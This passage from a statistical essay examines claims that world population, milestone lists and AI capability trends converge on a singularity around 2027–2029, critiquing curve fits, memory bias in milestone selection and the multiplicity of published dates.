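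Roodman replied that this was the wrong test and that the important question is whether B is above 0, since an exponent of 0.55 is well below 1 but still leads to infinity. This is a fair reply if the dispute is about whether the curve has a singularity. It helps less with finding a date, since the table above shows how far the date moves when the exponent changes from 1 to 0.55.

Garfinkel had also fitted the general equation to population estimates up to 1700 and got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. If B is 0.5, 2 per cent growth in 1960 gives a singularity in 2060, but if B is zero or negative, there is no singularity. So, on his reading, estimates covering nearly all of human history before the Industrial Revolution don't show whether t* exists, let alone whether it falls in the 2020s.

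Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected that growth had obviously sped up over that period. Output grew roughly fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before that, far more than any estimate of early population allows. This is a good argument against a single exponential, but it doesn't show that the acceleration was smooth, as a hyperbola requires.

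The alternative is that growth came in phases. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed three exponentials, one each for foraging, farming and industry, with a jump in the growth rate between them. Garfinkel found something like this plausible because the sources of growth seemed so different in each phase, perhaps human evolution in the first, new land and better crops in the second, and fossil fuels and organised research in the third. Christiano doubted that so many changes would have arrived together, and thought random bursts within a continuous acceleration would look much like separate phases.

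Roodman was open to the idea of phases, and had found a break in the nineteenth century in his own test. He pointed out that phases don't rule out an explosion, since Hanson's figures suggest that the next jump could bring a doubling time of days or weeks. But in that case the date depends on when the next phase begins, which can't be determined by fitting a curve to the earlier phases.

The early data are too poor to decide between these views. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is an assumed 4 million people multiplied by an assumed 400 dollars a year each. For early populations he relies on the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and he quotes their statement that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Garfinkel called most figures before 1800 guesses and noted that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per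 cent. He discounted his own regression for the same reason.

This also affects the 1960 margin of 5.5 years, which was calculated as if the population figures deviated from the curve independently of one another. The deviations are correlated, because a famine or a plague keeps the population low for generations and because historians estimate one century by working back from the next. A series with correlated deviations contains less information than its number of points suggests, so the true margin is wider than the calculated one.

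### Two fits to AI data

Recent attempts to find a singularity in AI measurements have run into the same problems, which are easier to see because the series are short.

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, February 2026) fits hyperbolas to five series: scores on MMLU (an exam for language models), the amount of AI text a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, and the share of code written by the assistant Copilot. The post is partly a joke and includes a countdown that shows milliseconds, but its statistical work is more careful than that in many serious papers.

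Pedersen first tried to fit one date to all five series together, but the fit kept improving as the date moved further into the future. A hyperbola with a very distant singularity date is almost a straight line, and a straight line fitted most of the data well. The best date was therefore the latest one the search allowed, which Pedersen notes does not identify a singularity.

The next step was to examine each series separately and keep only those whose R² peaked at a finite date and then declined. Only one of the five met this test, the count of papers on emergence, whose R² peaked at a date in 2034. Removing that series moved the fitted date back to the edge of the search range, while removing any of the others left it unchanged. A reader, Connor Shepherd, later found that three of the exam scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond because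 those scores had no influence on it.

The Copilot series had just two points. A hyperbola with an adjustable scale and offset can pass exactly through any two points whatever its singularity date, so this series doesn't favour one date over another. Exam scores can't rise above 100 per cent, so they could not have followed a hyperbola for long. Pedersen also dismissed exponential curves because they never reach infinity, which explains the preference for a hyperbola but isn't evidence that the papers follow one. Even the 2034 date has not been tested against an exponential fit, the most obvious alternative.

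A fit from the previous year did use that rival, but the comparison contained an error. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* (2025), argued that these lengths would grow to infinity along a curve of the form A/(t* − t)^q. The singularity date, t*, depended on the power q.

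| Power q | Date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

Each step in q adds about six months to the date. The fit kept improving as q rose, so the data could not usefully narrow down its value. The author therefore ruled out values above 3 by arguing separately that the curve should reach infinity within a few months of the first AI system able to do a month-long task.

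For q = 3, the date is two days after von Foerster's Friday the 13th, a coincidence the author noticed and called funny. The match is closer than any in the convergence claim, and it came from one of five possible exponents in an analysis that soon failed.

A reader called gjm found that the author had fitted the hyperbola to the task lengths themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in the original units. An exponential fitted to logarithms treats short and long tasks alike, so it misses the longest ones by more, and those misses make up most of the total error. When gjm fitted both curves the same way, the exponential had a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author checked, agreed and added a notice to the post saying that the idea had no experimental confirmation so far.

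### What a sound fit reports

Three checks would have exposed most of these problems. The first is a likelihood profile, which shows how well the curve fits at each possible t* when the other parameters are refitted, as in the recalculation for Modis's list. If the profile is flat across decades, a single date is misleading. The second is to compare the curve with rival functions, at least an exponential and a curve with a free B, all fitted with the same treatment of errors. The third is to refit the curve without the most recent points, which shows whether the date depends on the whole series or on one or two events. The fits discussed so far compare as follows.

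| Fit | Margin for t* | Rival functions | Recent points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, population | ± 5.5 years | none | three historical examples, without the calculations |
| Panov, revolutions | ± 15 years | none | no |
| Korotayev, both milestone lists | none | exponential, for Modis's list | no |
| Roodman, world output | ± 16 years | exponential | yes, to test levels of output |
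| Pedersen, AI series | 95% range from a profile | straight line | no, but whole series removed |
| The LessWrong post, AI task lengths | none | exponential, fitted differently | no |

Korotayev's comparison with an exponential is good evidence that the rates on Modis's list rise hyperbolically. But a hyperbola ending in 2060 would also have fit those rates clearly better than the exponential.

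## Whether milestone lists reflect memory rather than history

Korotayev's fits show that the rates on both milestone lists rise hyperbolically. They don't establish that history did the same, because people chose the milestones. Most people remember last year in more detail than a year of their childhood, and general histories usually spend more pages on the twentieth century than on the tenth. A compiler who also gives recent events more detail will produce a list that seems to speed up even if events never did. One of the clearest accounts of this memory effect comes from someone who had compiled an accelerating list himself.

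### Schmidhuber's list and his doubts about it

Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* starts from a pattern in computing, where the intervals between breakthroughs have roughly halved. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, and the idea of a programmable computer came about two centuries later. The theory of computation and the first working computers followed after another century, and the World Wide Web after another half-century, in 1990. If the intervals kept halving, the next breakthrough would come by 2015 and the series would end between 2030 and 2040.

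He then extended the idea to the last 40,000 years. He set the end at 2040, took 80 years as a human lifetime, and matched the subjects of the main chapters in history books to a series of dates, each half as far from 2040 as the one before.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Year | Some of the developments listed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
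| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | Writing |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | 760 CE | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, Western printing, the Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines |
| 1 | 1960 | Computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

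Each interval is half of x, the time left before 2040, so the rate is exactly 2/x. The exponent of 1 and the constant of 2 are almost the same as in Korotayev's fits. But Schmidhuber chose 2040 rather than estimating it from these events. He placed the points by arithmetic and asked readers to allow each one an error of "not much more than 10 percent". The error is sometimes larger. Elsewhere in the article he puts the Reformation at about 1516, which is 524 years before 2040 rather than 640, an error of 18 per cent.

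A later version of the list, in Schmidhuber's essay *2006* (2007), continues to about 2020 and 2030. He wondered whether self-improving machines might cause more revolutions in the decade before 2040 than had occurred in all previous millennia.

In both versions he tells readers to take the list "with a grain of salt". He was born in 1963, would very much like to see the end of the series, and probably should not expect to live long past 2040. He admits this may have led him to notice patterns that suit his wishes and ignore others. He makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil, who supported his own claim with lists from several historians. The historians were all contemporary, so they probably shared a bias.

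Schmidhuber imagines historians in 1525 compiling a list of milestones. They could have picked Western printing (about 1444), Columbus's voyage to America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 24 years, and history ends around 1540. Schmidhuber obviously chose these events to fit the pattern, but a historian of 1525 might well have thought them the three most important of the age.

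He then suggests a general rule that individuals and societies devote equal amounts of memory to longer and longer stretches of time as they look further back. The period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period from four to eight, which is twice as long. Only a few important memories survive this compression. He thinks the rule may explain why there have always been plenty of prophets announcing that the end is near.

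### A list with no acceleration behind it

Suppose a compiler in 2000 follows Schmidhuber's rule exactly and records one event at each of the ages 25, 50, 100, 200 years and so on. After an event of age A, the next event has age A/2, so the gap is A/2 years and the rate is 2/A events per year.

| Year of the event | Age in 2000 | Years to the next event listed | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
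| 1200 | 800 | 400 | 0.0025 |
| 1600 | 400 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 1800 | 200 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1900 | 100 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 1950 | 50 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 1975 | 25 | none yet | none yet |

If t* is 2000, each event's age equals the time left before t*. A hyperbola with an exponent of 1 and a constant C of 2 then fits every point exactly (R² = 1). With 28 events, the list would reach back 3.4 billion years and be about as long as Modis's, which has 27.

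The example doesn't require history to speed up. If one notable event had happened every year since life began, the compiler would keep one of the 25 events between 25 and 50 years ago and one of the 1.7 billion in the oldest interval. The list would look the same if history had been slowing down, because the rule keeps one event from each period, however many there were.

The published constants are 2.05 for Modis's list and 1.89 for Panov's, both close to the 2 in the example. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, since the example gives 2 only because its ages double. If each event is r times as old as the next, the constant is r/(r − 1), which is 3 when r is 1.5 and 1.5 when r is 3.

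The constant therefore depends mainly on how many events a compiler spreads over the available time. Suppose the time left shrinks by the same factor at each event, and by a factor of 100 million from the first event to the last, roughly as it does on Panov's list. With 20 intervals the constant is 1.7, and with 30 it is 2.2. Two people who each want a list of at most a few dozen events, going back to the origin of life, will get similar constants whatever they believe about history. The limit on how long a readable list can be partly explains the closeness that astonished Korotayev.

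### The gap between the lists and their dates

In this simple form, the memory effect predicts that t* falls in the year a list was compiled, but the fitted dates are later. The fit to Modis's list gives 2029, 29 years after the list's "present" of 2000, and the fit to Panov's list gives 2027, 24 years after he presented it in 2003.

Chance could account for some of this. The approximate 95 per cent range for Modis's list begins in 2003, so a true value of 2000 is just outside it. But both dates miss in the same direction, and a real acceleration towards the late 2020s would explain that without extra assumptions.

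A small change to the memory rule would also explain it. As Schmidhuber remarks in the later essay, the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. A careful compiler may therefore be slow to add new milestones. Suppose the compiler of 2000 lists events that are 25, 75, 175 and 375 years old. The intervals between them still halve, from 200 to 100 to 50 years. If the halving continues, the remaining intervals add up to 50 years, so the series ends in 2025, 50 years after the last event in 1975.

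A memory effect with a lag of about 25 years gives the published dates. Schmidhuber's historians of 1525 also have a lag, of 15 years. But nobody measured the lag independently, and a critic who can choose it after seeing the answer can match almost any date. The gap is modest evidence for real acceleration, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who already finds the lag plausible.

### Modis on his own milestones

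Modis, who compiled one of the two lists, has suggested that the acceleration may be an illusion. He first published the passage in 2012, in a book of essays on the singularity, over what he calls the "vehement objections" of the editor, and he reprints it in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025).

In the passage, a woman tells him he should have included Facebook because it is as important as the internet. He asks whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, and whether anyone in a thousand years will know what Facebook was, or even the internet. People are more aware of recent events, and fewer events stand out the further back they look. Modis wrote that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". History would then seem to be approaching a singularity in every period, and that impression would not depend on 2025, 2045 or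 any other year.

In 2025 he accepts that there is some truth in this but gives three reasons for trusting his list. First, he selects only a handful of milestones over 700,000 years, all of the highest importance, and their importance should still be clear despite the passage of time. Second, the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, heavily influence his fits, and people are unlikely to have forgotten anything that important within a few centuries. Third, he thinks it unlikely that anyone has overlooked a recent milestone, because people recognised most of them at once (the internet and AI) or even in advance (nuclear energy).

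His reasons answer the concern that compilers have forgotten great events. But the memory effect can arise without anyone forgetting the Renaissance, if compilers treat several centuries of it as one milestone while giving the internet and AI one each, 28 years apart. People have also been quick to judge many things important that later turned out to matter little, as the Facebook story suggests. This problem is worse because the latest milestones, which are the hardest to judge, have the most influence on t*.

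The way he builds the list is also a problem. For the 2025 article, Modis assembled 128 milestones from several sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, a Nobel laureate in biochemistry and ChatGPT. To reduce them to 14, he sorted them into time bins that widen geometrically towards the past and took his dates from the clusters. In a second version, he used only the 56 events that appear at least twice in the data and gave each occupied bin one date, averaging the dates if there were several events.

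This is very close to Schmidhuber's rule. If the 56 events had been spread evenly over time, taking one date per bin would still have produced intervals that grow towards the past, as long as most of the bins contained an event. Modis says he used the same approach in 2002, in the study behind the list that Korotayev fitted. The raw milestones are also more crowded in recent times, so the bins didn't create the whole pattern, but they would have made it smoother.

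### Korotayev's reply

The Weber–Fechner law, a general principle in psychology, leads to the same kind of list. Under this law, the smallest difference a person can notice is proportional to the size of what is being judged. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 105 needs a difference of about 10 grams at 200. Equal steps in sensation therefore correspond to equal ratios in the world.

Perceived time seems to behave similarly. Kosheleva and Kreinovich report in *Space-Time Perception* (2025) that a logarithm describes the relation between subjective and physical time better than a power law does. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 25 to 50 years ago is as long as the step from one to two billion years ago. A compiler who chooses milestones that feel evenly spaced will therefore produce a hyperbola with an exponent of 1. Applying this result to the origin of life is speculative, because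 no one has experienced time on that scale.

Two chapters of the book that Korotayev and LePoire edited in 2020 address the subject. In one, Widdowson examines the lists in terms of perspective and perception. According to *Fresh Look at the Global History*, Harper's (2020) review of the book, Widdowson reconciles Modis's data with Panov's and concludes that the history of complexity is a chain of S-shaped curves inside one large S-shaped curve. If Widdowson is right, the hyperbola describes only the rising part of the process, and its singularity date does not correspond to any event.

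In the other chapter, *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev (2020) responds to the memory effect. He grants that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce series with a hyperbolic shape, but maintains that "the actual hyperbolic acceleration of the global megaevolution" is the main explanation for the pattern in Panov's and Modis's lists. (Megaevolution here means the growth of complexity from the first life to modern society.) A good hyperbolic fit therefore can't show by itself which explanation is right. Harper thinks the chapter clearly shows that the pattern is real.

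Korotayev's fullest case for real acceleration in the human period is in an article in Russian, *О взаимосвязи между формулой увеличения планетарной сложности и уравнением гиперболического роста численности* (2020), on how the formulas for complexity and population are related. He turns the regularity in Fomin's calculations, which Sergei Kapitsa had noticed in the 1990s, into a formula. If n is the number of transitions so far and α is the factor by which population grows from one to the next, then

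N = k · αⁿ

where N is population and k is a constant. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(N/k)/ln α. If population follows a hyperbola with t* = 2027, the rate of transitions is the slope of n:

dn/dt = 1/(ln α · (2027 − t))

This is a hyperbola with the same date. He attributes it to the usual feedback between population and invention that the economist Michael Kremer and others describe. If one person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, a population twice as large should produce twice as many new ideas.

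He then compares the rates on Panov's list with estimates of world population. The correlation is 0.997, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. It is 0.992 for a separate list of technological transitions by Leonid Grinin and colleagues. Korotayev writes that he hadn't expected such strong support and concludes that the common pattern is no accident.

The correlations are much weaker evidence than they appear, because a list made purely by memory would correlate just as well. The invented list from 2000 has ten rates for events between 50 and 25,600 years old. Their correlation with Korotayev's population hyperbola for the same years is 0.993, because both series rise steeply towards a date near the present.

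Korotayev's explanation also requires compilers to have recorded the Stone Age as thoroughly as the twentieth century, which is hard to believe. If the share of events they record falls as a power of age, the exponent of the list is the exponent of real history plus the exponent of forgetting. The fits give a total of about 1, and his derivation attributes all of it to history. If forgetting contributed 0.3, history's own exponent would be 0.7, and the rate of transitions would no longer be proportional to population.

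Even so, Korotayev can point to population growth as good evidence that memory does not explain all of the acceleration. Population figures do not depend on which events people remember, and they show growth that sped up enormously before the 1970s. Early figures are often guesses, but errors in them could not create the rise of the last few centuries. At least one important part of history did accelerate, and it would be strange if invention had not accelerated with it.

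The population figures can't support the whole of either list, though, because they have nothing to do with the origin of life or the first mammals. Even within human history, their support may be narrow. Valentin Kononov argues in *Мистика и истина гиперболического закона*, a Russian study of the population law, that the classic results rest almost entirely on estimates for 1650 to 1970, and that in other periods growth followed different laws and alternated with stagnation. Only three of Modis's 27 milestones fall between 1650 and 1970.

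Korotayev and LePoire give a weaker defence in their summary of the book. They note that human perception raises doubts about whether the trends are real, then add that the trend seems to help people understand long time scales. A timeline could help in this way even if its shape came from memory.

### Lists from different years

The two explanations make different predictions about lists from different periods. If memory produces the acceleration, t* should depend on when the list was compiled. A list from 1950 should give a date around 1950, or around 1975 with a lag of 25 years. If a real law leads to 2029, a good list should give roughly that date no matter when it was compiled.

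The population series gives 2027 without using milestone lists. If the date from a milestone list is just the year the list was compiled plus about 25, the two kinds of series converge only because Modis and Panov happened to be working shortly after 2000.

| List | Year of the list | t* | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2000 | 2029 | 29 |
| Panov | 2003 | 2027 | 24 |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | 2040 (chosen) | 34 |
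| Modis, with AI added | 2025 | about 2046 | 21 |

The last row is a new calculation. Modis now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone after the internet, which gives the 1995 milestone a gap of 28 years. With the exponent held at 1 and the constant at Korotayev's 2.054, adding this gap moves the best-fitting singularity date from about 2032 to about 2046.

The later lists tend to give later dates, as the memory effect predicts, but four rows are very little evidence. Schmidhuber chose his date, and the last list is just the first list with one gap added. A real slowdown after 1995 would also have moved the date later, so the change is clearer evidence against a fixed date of 2029 than for the memory effect.

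Modis's own curve has moved in a similar way. He fits a bell-shaped curve, not a hyperbola, to the growth of complexity. In 2002 he expected the internet milestone to be at the peak. In the 2025 fit it comes slightly before the peak, which is close to the AI milestone. In both studies, the turning point of a timeline that begins hundreds of thousands of years ago or earlier falls almost exactly in the author's own time.

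Lists compiled only a few years apart can't show whether the pattern comes from memory or history. The typical error in t* for a list like Modis's is about 16 years, so two independent lists would need to be some 45 years apart before the expected shift clearly exceeded the noise. Chronologies from around 1900 would be far better. The comparison would have to stay within human history, because their compilers had no reliable dates for early life, but the predicted values of t* differ by about a century. The fit should give a date between 1900 and 1925 if the lists reflect memory, and about 2029 if the law is real.

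The entries in a list compiled in 1900 would also help test for the memory effect. Modis's list has nothing between 1775 and 1900. A compiler in 1900 who shared his view of history would also have left most of the nineteenth century blank, whereas one influenced by the memory effect would have filled it with milestones, perhaps the railway, the telegraph and the telephone.

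## How many other dates could have been reported

The convergence claim rests on three dates: 2027 for population, 2027 for Panov's list and 2029 for Modis's. Analysts have calculated at least thirteen other dates, from 1921 to 3130, using similar series. The agreement among the three is less impressive because they were selected from at least sixteen, even if whoever selected them did not intend to hide the rest.

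### The published dates

The two earliest dates come from the American historian Henry Adams. In 1909 he divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, ending in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, the same steps lead to 2025. Neither date is strictly a singularity, because taking further square roots would give an endless series of phases whose lengths approach one year.

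In 1976, the political scientist Rein Taagepera got a singularity date of 2005 from estimates of world output. Thirty years later, Korotayev and two colleagues fitted newer estimates and got 2005 again. In 2000, the astrophysicist Laurent Nottale and two colleagues got 2080 from the dates of economic crises since the Neolithic, and in 2001 Sergey Grinchenko calculated 1981 from stages of evolution. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, settled on 2052. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, got 2030 from population since 1700 and 3130 from population before that.

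In an interview with Technology Networks, *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, Korotayev also says that one singularity occurred in 2018 and that the next will come in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. Both dates come from a study of technology since 40,000 BCE that he wrote with Leonid Grinin and others in 2020. The study divides that time into four ages of production, which last about 30,000, 9,400, 525 and (for the current "cyber" age) 135 to 160 years. Korotayev has therefore given five different dates: 2005, 2018, 2027, 2029 and 2106.

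A single model can give several dates, depending on which event is being dated. Roodman got a median of 2047 for the year in which world output becomes infinite. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a commentary by one of his colleagues, uses the same model but gives 2043 as the year by which growth has an even chance of having reached 30 per cent a year.

The table leaves out the fits to a few years of AI data. A dash means that no margin is known.

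| Author and year | Series | Method | Date | Margin (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | phases of history | square roots | 1921 or 2025 | – |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | population | power law | 2027 | ± 5.5 |
| Taagepera, 1976 | world output | growth model | 2005 | – |
| Nottale and colleagues, 2000 | economic crises | shrinking intervals | 2080 | ± 30 |
| Grinchenko, 2001 | stages of evolution | his own | 1981 | – |
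| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | population and share prices | power law with waves | 2052 | ± 10 |
| Panov, 2005 | his revolutions | shrinking intervals | 2004 | ± 15 |
| Korotayev and colleagues, 2006 | world output | squared hyperbola | 2005 | – |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Modis's milestones | power law | 2029 | – |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Panov's revolutions | power law | 2027 | – |
| Roodman, 2020 | world output | growth with random shocks | 2047 | ± 16 |
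| Grinin and colleagues, 2020 | technology | hyperbola | 2018 and 2106 | ± 20–30 for 2106 |
| Yakovenko, 2025 | population, 1700–2000 | near-hyperbola | 2030 | – |
| Yakovenko, 2025 | population to 1700 | near-hyperbola | 3130 | – |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | none | opinion | 2045 | – |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | chapters of history books | chosen, not fitted | 2040 | – |

### A rival agreement on 2052

Johansen and Sornette examined world population, world output and six share indices, including the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790. They concluded that all of these pointed to a singularity at about the same time, 2052 ± 10, and called the agreement "quite remarkable to say the least". Their date is 25 years later than the 1960 estimate, although both use world population data. The stated margins don't overlap, since the 1960 range ends in 2032 and theirs begins in 2042.

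At first they found that very different dates fitted the data almost equally well. They therefore fixed a date in advance, plotted each series against the time left until that date on logarithmic scales, and checked whether the points lay roughly on a straight line. Population passed this test for 2030, 2040 and 2050, and world output for 2040, 2050 and 2060. They did not estimate a separate best date for world output, so its agreement with 2052 means only that 2052 was not ruled out. They also fitted the number of people for population but the logarithm of the series for output and share prices, so series that shared a date could still follow different curves.

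Simple power-law fits with the date left free gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P, another American share index. The population exponent was 1.9, almost twice the 0.99 reported in 1960, because a later date needs a higher exponent to produce the same rise. This weakens Korotayev's argument from the exponents, since the population exponent is close to 1 only if the date is early enough.

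Johansen and Sornette thought these dates unreliable and moved to a more flexible curve, with waves that speed up as the singularity approaches:

N = A + (t* − t)^z · [B + C · cos(ω · ln(t* − t) + φ)]

The logarithm inside the cosine makes each wave shorter than the last by a constant factor, about 2.7 in the best fit. The full formula has seven adjustable parameters, and the main population series had 18 points. Adding the cosine term, which has three of those parameters, cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size. Three extra parameters will always reduce the error somewhat, but a drop that large counts in the formula's favour.

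The best fit to the population data now gave a date of 2056, and a second solution gave 2079. The curve was refitted to eight versions of the data to test how stable the date was.

| Population data used | t* |
|---|---|
| Year 0 to 1970 | 2034 |
| Year 0 to 1980 | 2043 |
| Year 0 to 1990 | 2043 |
| Year 0 to 1998 | 2056 |
| Year 0 to 1999 | 2062 |
| 1000 to 1998 | 2053 |
| 1250 to 1998 | 2059 |
| 1500 to 1998 | 2058 |

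They set aside the result for 1970 as a discrepancy. The other seven dates run from 2043 to 2062, which gives 2052 ± 10. This margin is the spread among fits to largely the same data, and it may be much narrower than a proper margin of error. The date also tends to move later as the series gets longer, and somebody doing the same work in 1970 would have reported 2034.

Johansen and Sornette needed an even more flexible formula to fit the Dow Jones. They discarded most of the fits because the parameters looked unreasonable, partly in comparison with values they had found before earlier stock-market crashes. The five remaining fits gave dates of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. Johansen and Sornette preferred the 2053 fit, which had the smallest error and the most plausible parameters, but its error was smaller than that of the 2046 fit by less than one part in ten thousand. Readers can count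 these alternatives only because they reported them openly.

They were generous about what counts as agreement. They wrote that their early results confirmed the 1960 analysis, which had given 2026, and in a late note they called it striking that Nottale's 2080 ± 30 was compatible with their own date. Those two dates are 54 years apart. Nottale's intervals also shrink by a factor of 1.32 each time, compared with 2.7 for theirs, so the two series don't obviously follow the same pattern.

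### Population before and after 1700

Yakovenko criticises Johansen and Sornette for choosing their trial dates arbitrarily. His own approach was to look for changes in the growth law. He started from an equation with an exponential part and a hyperbolic part:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

When the population is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As the population rises, the second term comes to dominate and the curve bends towards a singularity. The constants T and C determine when this happens.

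The curve becomes infinite in 3130 when fitted to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1700, and in 2030 when fitted to data from 1700 to 2000. The two curves cross in about 1693, when there were about 580 million people, and at that point the yearly increase in population roughly quadruples. Yakovenko attributes the change to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the heavy use of fossil fuels. He forecasts that the population will peak in 2030 rather than become infinite.

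This result makes it harder to treat 2027 as the endpoint of a law that has held since antiquity. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that Elizabeth I could have predicted their date to within 110 years. Yakovenko's fit to data ending almost a century after her death misses his later date by 1,100 years. The comparison isn't exact because he used a different function and newer estimates, but any fitter has to choose a function and a set of estimates.

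### The fitter's choices

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this kind of problem a garden of forking paths. A researcher may run only one analysis and report it honestly. But if the choice of analysis depended on the data, slightly different data would have led to another reasonable analysis and perhaps another striking result. The usual calculation of how surprising a result is leaves out those other analyses, so it makes the result look more surprising than it is.

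Physicists correct for something similar, the look-elsewhere effect, when they search for a new particle without knowing its mass. If random noise produces a convincing bump at any particular mass once in 1,000 experiments, a search of 100 separate masses has about a 10 per cent chance of finding such a bump somewhere. Physicists therefore calculate the chance that noise would produce a bump anywhere in the search, as well as the chance that it would produce one at the mass where the bump appeared.

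The main choices in fitting a curve to find a singularity date are which data series, period, function and fitting method to use, and how to date vague events. Each choice can move the singularity date by decades.

| Choice | Alternatives | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Series | population or world output | 2027 or 2005 |
| First year | population from 10,000 BCE (to 1700) or from 1700 (to 2000) | 3130 or 2030 |
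| Last year | population to 1970 or to 1999 | 2034 or 2062 |
| Function | population without waves or with them | 2078 or 2056 |
| Method | Panov's list fitted by position or by gap | 2004 or 2027 |
| Vague events | Adams's mechanical phase ends in 1900 or 2000 | 1921 or 2025 |

The first-year row changes the last year as well, so it shows the effect of the whole period.

Publication also filters out some dates. Hardly anyone presents a date that has already passed as a forecast. Grinchenko interpreted the years after 1981 as a slowdown, and Korotayev says the same of the years after 2018. A remote date makes a poor forecast too, and Yakovenko uses a date of 3130 only to describe how the population grew before 1700. The dates that people collect and compare therefore tend to be a few decades ahead, and dates within a narrow range match more often.

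With this many dates in circulation, near-matches are easy to find. Korotayev remarks that Adams's 2025 is close to 2027, that Panov's 2004 is very close to the 2005 date for world output, and that Grinchenko's 1981 fits well with 1973, the year he gives for the turn in population growth. He calls 2029 "not so much different" from Kurzweil's 2045 and identical to a more recent date of Kurzweil's, though that date is for human immortality, which Korotayev thinks can count as "a sort of singularity". His main argument doesn't need these asides, but the gaps between the dates he compares in them range from zero to 16 years.

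### The chance of a match within two years

If three dates are named in advance and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 75-year period, the chance that all three fall within two years of each other is about 0.21 per cent. The chance that two particular dates both fall in the two years after the third is (2/75)², and any of the three could be the earliest, which gives 3 × (2/75)², ignoring a negligible correction for the end of the period. On these assumptions, a match as close as 2027, 2027 and 2029 would happen by chance about once in 500 times.

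But nobody named these three dates in advance. Of the sixteen calculated dates in the table, twelve fall in the 75 years from 1981 to 2055:

1981, 2004, 2005, 2005, 2018, 2025, 2027, 2027, 2029, 2030, 2047, 2052

Twelve dates contain 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 different sets of three. If the dates were random, the expected number of sets falling within two years would be 220 × 0.0021, or 0.46. The chance of at least one such set is lower, about 31 per cent, because close sets tend to occur together. For example, four dates within the same two years make four close sets. A coincidence with odds of 500 to 1 against it for three particular dates is therefore fairly ordinary when it could involve any three of the twelve.

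The answer also depends on how close a match has to be, which the people making the claim decided after seeing the dates.

| Largest gap allowed | Chance for three named dates | Expected sets among twelve dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.21% | 0.46 |
| 5 years | 1.3% | 2.8 |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 10.7 |

If analysts only report dates within a 50-year range, the expected number of two-year matches among twelve dates also rises, from 0.46 to about 1.0.

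This calculation assumes that the dates are independent and evenly spread, but they don't appear to be. They contain three sets that each fall within two years, compared with an expected 0.46, and these form two separate clusters, one at 2004–2005 and one at 2025–2029. Twelve random dates would produce two such clusters only 2 or 3 times in 100. Dependence between the fits therefore explains the pattern as a whole better than chance alone does. For example, both 2005 dates come from world output, and Panov's list appears in both clusters because two people fitted it differently.

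The earlier cluster also gives a reason to doubt the later one. Its three dates come from two kinds of series and fall within a single year, so they agree more closely than 2027, 2027 and 2029. Around 2003, someone could have used Taagepera's date and Panov's to argue that world output and the history of life were both heading for a singularity in about 2005. That argument would have been about as good as the present one, but no singularity occurred in 2005.

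### The date that came first

Korotayev has a good reply to part of this. Von Foerster and colleagues published their date more than forty years before either milestone list, so nobody chose that date to match the lists. Korotayev didn't design the lists, and his reasons for using these versions had nothing to do with t*. He also reports 1921, 1981, 2004 and 2005, which someone looking for a match would have left out.

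If 2027 is a fixed target, a random date in a 75-year period has a 4/75, or 5.3 per cent, chance of falling within two years of it. The chance that two other dates, if independent, both fall that close is 0.28 per cent, about as small as before.

However, each list can give more than one date. Modis's gives 2029, about 2005 without its latest gap, and about 2070 if the analyst fits the rates instead of their logarithms. Panov's gives 2027, 2004 by his own method, and 2014 from its last three events. Suppose each list gives three random dates, any of which could have been reported. The chance that a list has at least one date near the target is then 15 per cent, and the chance that both lists do is 2.3 per cent. World output also gives a second possible target, 2005, which Korotayev had already calculated. The chance that both lists have a date near the same target, whichever of the two it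 is, is between 4 and 5 per cent.

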